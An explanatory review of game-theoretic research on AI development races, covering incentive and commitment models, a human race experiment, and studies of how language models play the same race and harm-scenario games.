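*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe teams change their rivals' speed, since speed decides a short race. A team can slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, as punishment, or speed up one that was safe, as a reward. Either action also slows the team that takes it. In practice, a company might slow a rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, and help one by sharing knowledge or staff.

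Punishment can promote safety even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. If each loses 1.125 steps per round, the punisher stops making progress and the unsafe team still wins, but it needs about 264 rounds instead of 67. Its average prize per round drops from 150 to 38, so safety has the advantage at risks above 56% instead of 78%. Han and colleagues point out that such an inefficient punishment would usually fail in a Prisoner's Dilemma or public-goods game. It works here only because winning later is worth less. A developer that expects a lasting advantage from winning might not mind the delay much, even though its rival would have given up the race to impose it.

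If a safe team gives up only 0.3 in speed to slow its unsafe rival by 1, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher now wins. Punishing is then advantageous at every level of risk, including those where the model's teams would do better if both were unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Their model allows only safe teams to punish, and only in response to unsafe conduct, whereas the agents in Perolat and colleagues' orchard used their beams on any competitor.

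Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow down the giver. If a team gives up 1.5 steps to add 3 to its rival's speed, two teams that reward each other both move at 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5 steps per round, which is faster than an unsafe team. The risk above which rewarding has the advantage over unsafe development falls from 78% to 44%. But a safe team does better by accepting help and giving none, so rewarding teams remain rare. They matter mainly because they can displace unsafe teams, and ordinary safe teams can then displace the rewarding teams.

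Punishment is at least as effective as reward in the zone where regulation helps, except when rewards are both large and very efficient. Rewards have the advantage of not suppressing unsafe development where it is preferable in the model. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when the danger is clearly high. The case for rewards is weaker if the low-risk zone comes mostly from averaging payoffs over rounds. An AI company also probably couldn't speed up a competitor by twice as much as it slowed itself down, though sharing the results of expensive safety research might come closest.

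### Commitments that developers can refuse

A regulator who doesn't know the risk might also let developers choose whether to accept a rule. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two teams can promise each other beforehand that they will be safe. The promise takes effect only if both agree. If a team breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A team that refuses to promise can be unsafe without any penalty.

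The population can contain five strategies:

1. Some teams promise and keep their word, but leave punishment to others.
2. Some do the same and also punish partners that break the promise. This strategy is unnecessary when an institution does the punishing.
3. Some promise and then develop unsafely.
4. Some refuse to promise and develop unsafely.
5. Some refuse to promise but are safe anyway.

In the main version, teams with either of the first two strategies are unsafe when their rival refuses to promise, which removes most of the reward for refusing. At a risk of 60%, an unsafe team would average 60 per round against a safe rival, but a team that refuses to promise meets an unsafe rival and averages only 30. By promising and keeping its word, it could average 50, minus any small cost of making the agreement. At a risk of 20%, a team averages 60 by refusing and 50 by keeping a promise, so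 both teams prefer to refuse. Teams therefore choose what is better for the pair, and no regulator has to estimate the risk.

Without punishment, a team could still do best by promising and then cheating, which would earn it an average of 60 at a risk of 60%. With the cheap punishment described above, the cheating team loses the race. Han and colleagues report that commitments backed by either kind of sanction led to socially beneficial outcomes throughout the short races they studied. In the zone where regulation helps, these commitments also led to more safety than punishment alone did. Using an institution also prevents teams from free-riding on others' willingness to punish.

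Anthropic's 2026 offer to pause if rivals verifiably did the same has much the same structure, but with no penalty for breaking the agreement. The model also shows that such an offer needs to be conditional, because a team that promises to be safe whatever its rival does gives the rival a reason to refuse. That refusal is harmless to others only if a disaster would hurt just the unsafe team that caused it, and not the public.

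### A race between volunteers

Populations that copy success only roughly approximate how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested people in a similar race. Online volunteers played in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which advanced them 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately.

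| Own choice | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk if the maximum was 60%.

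Over nine rounds, the expected length, players who never change their choice can expect these totals.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 50 | 56 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | −10 | 22 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | −47 | 1 |

At 10%, even two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. The games at 60% and 90% are Stag Hunts. At 60%, a player should be safe if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will be safe, while at 90% it needs to be only 3% confident.

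Fernández Domingos and Han's two main preregistered predictions were that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, would predict their behaviour. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players were unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers later added the 10% group, which was unsafe 64.0% of the time. This difference was modest and no longer significant in regressions that accounted for players' characteristics.

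Some of the unsafe play at 90% makes sense. A player who is unsafe once in nine rounds beats an always-safe rival by half a step, at a risk of only 10%. But that can't explain unsafe choices in more than half of all rounds.

The researchers then explored what else might predict unsafe choices, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. This link was weaker and just missed statistical significance in another analysis, which allowed each pair to have its own overall level of unsafe play. Players who were unsafe in the first round also tended to be unsafe later.

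The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, being behind predicted unsafe play, but the result was significant only if the regression included first-round choices. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to be unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player sure of losing could earn extra points from unsafe play without risk.

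An unsafe winner also risked only its own earnings, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would treat a catastrophe that harms everyone. It is closer to a test of liability, since the setback works like a fine that sometimes takes everything an unsafe winner earned. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no visible effect, which suggests that bigger penalties may do little once people are responding mainly to each other. Companies with legal departments may weigh a penalty more carefully than volunteers playing one short race for a few pounds.

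### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and compared their choices with the volunteers' choices. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The next table shows unsafe choices by maximum risk for five of the models. Its figures for people exclude the first round, and its last row gives the main prediction from an evolutionary model of the game.

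| Players | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Neither people nor these models switched nearly as sharply as evolutionary theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han could fit the human results only by assuming that players were much less responsive to payoffs and more likely to switch at random. Claude Opus 5 was the most sensitive to risk, choosing the unsafe option in nearly every decision when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high. This pattern would also give two identical players the highest payoffs.

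GPT-5.4-nano's averages were similar to people's, but its decisions followed a different pattern. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted people's choices, compared with 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also differed from one another much more than copies of one model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven typical patterns of play, people's races fell into all of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

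Instructions had a far larger effect on the models than the rules of the game did. Telling a model that its company's leader liked taking risks, instead of avoiding them, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to unsafe play.

A model may also choose without understanding the game. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters. Larger models may well do better, but the result is a good reason to test comprehension before treating any model's choices as strategy.

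In a version with more players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results don't contradict the theoretical finding that extra competitors make a race more dangerous, because the test covered only two small models, ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and changed the payoffs along with the number of players.

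GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which is consistent with the falling-behind account. When its instructions favoured risk, it was unsafe more often when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe players move faster and so lead more often. The same problem affects any attempt to use a real race to learn whether falling behind makes developers careless.

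### Describing a mechanism to a model

None of the models in Pham and colleagues' study could punish a rival or sign an agreement. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five such mechanisms, though in single decisions instead of a race. It turns AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate development, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

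Fifteen models, each playing against itself, reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 57% of the Stag Hunts. A self-interested player has more reason to cooperate in a Stag Hunt, but several models cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
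| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

The story around the payoffs strongly affected the models' choices. When the researchers removed it and showed only the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemmas, the models chose the selfish option about 91% of the time. A model that favours restraint in a story about weapons may therefore be responding more to the subject than to the incentives.

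Cobben and colleagues then added a paragraph to each scenario describing a mechanism, and tested six models. Across all types of game, the models reached the best outcome 62% of the time without a mechanism. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised this by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. Messages, side payments and contracts with penalties also helped.

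This result may be weaker evidence against contracts than it looks. In Christoffersen and colleagues' simulations, where contracts did very well, the contracts changed the agents' rewards, and the agents trained under them. Here the models only read that an agreement existed. They are also trained to follow instructions, so a mediator's advice may influence them more than it would a rival government.

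Contracts and messages backfired in Chicken, where the best reply to a rival that backs down is to press ahead. Models often refused to give way when told that the other side would, and mutual disaster rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. A one-sided promise of full safety work could have a similar effect in an AI race with strong greed.

### What race games have not yet tested

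The race games cover some mechanisms much better than others. Evolutionary models support sanctions that slow the offender and commitments that lapse if a rival refuses to join. The evidence from people concerns only private risk and gives little support to larger penalties. It is also a reason for caution about influence, because the behavior people most clearly copied was unsafe.

None of these games includes reputation, aversion to unequal gains or rewards for influencing others as a mechanism. In 2020, Han and colleagues named reputation and guilt as subjects for future work. Bova and colleagues do add the sharing of gains to a race in their analysis of the windfall clause, but they calculate choices instead of observing them. No published race experiment appears to have let people make a binding agreement. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitment, monitoring, liability and a coordinated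 slowdown among the extensions they would like to see.

A contract would be easy to add to their experiment. At a maximum risk of 60%, two players who stick to one choice expect 59 points each if both are safe and 27 if both are unsafe, so both have a reason to sign. If the contract made an unsafe player pay a safe one more than about 22 points, whatever happened in the race, safety would become the better choice whether the rival was safe or unsafe. At a maximum risk of 10%, two unsafe players expect slightly more than two safe ones, so they would have no reason to sign. A contract could benefit both players at that risk only if researchers added a loss that they share.
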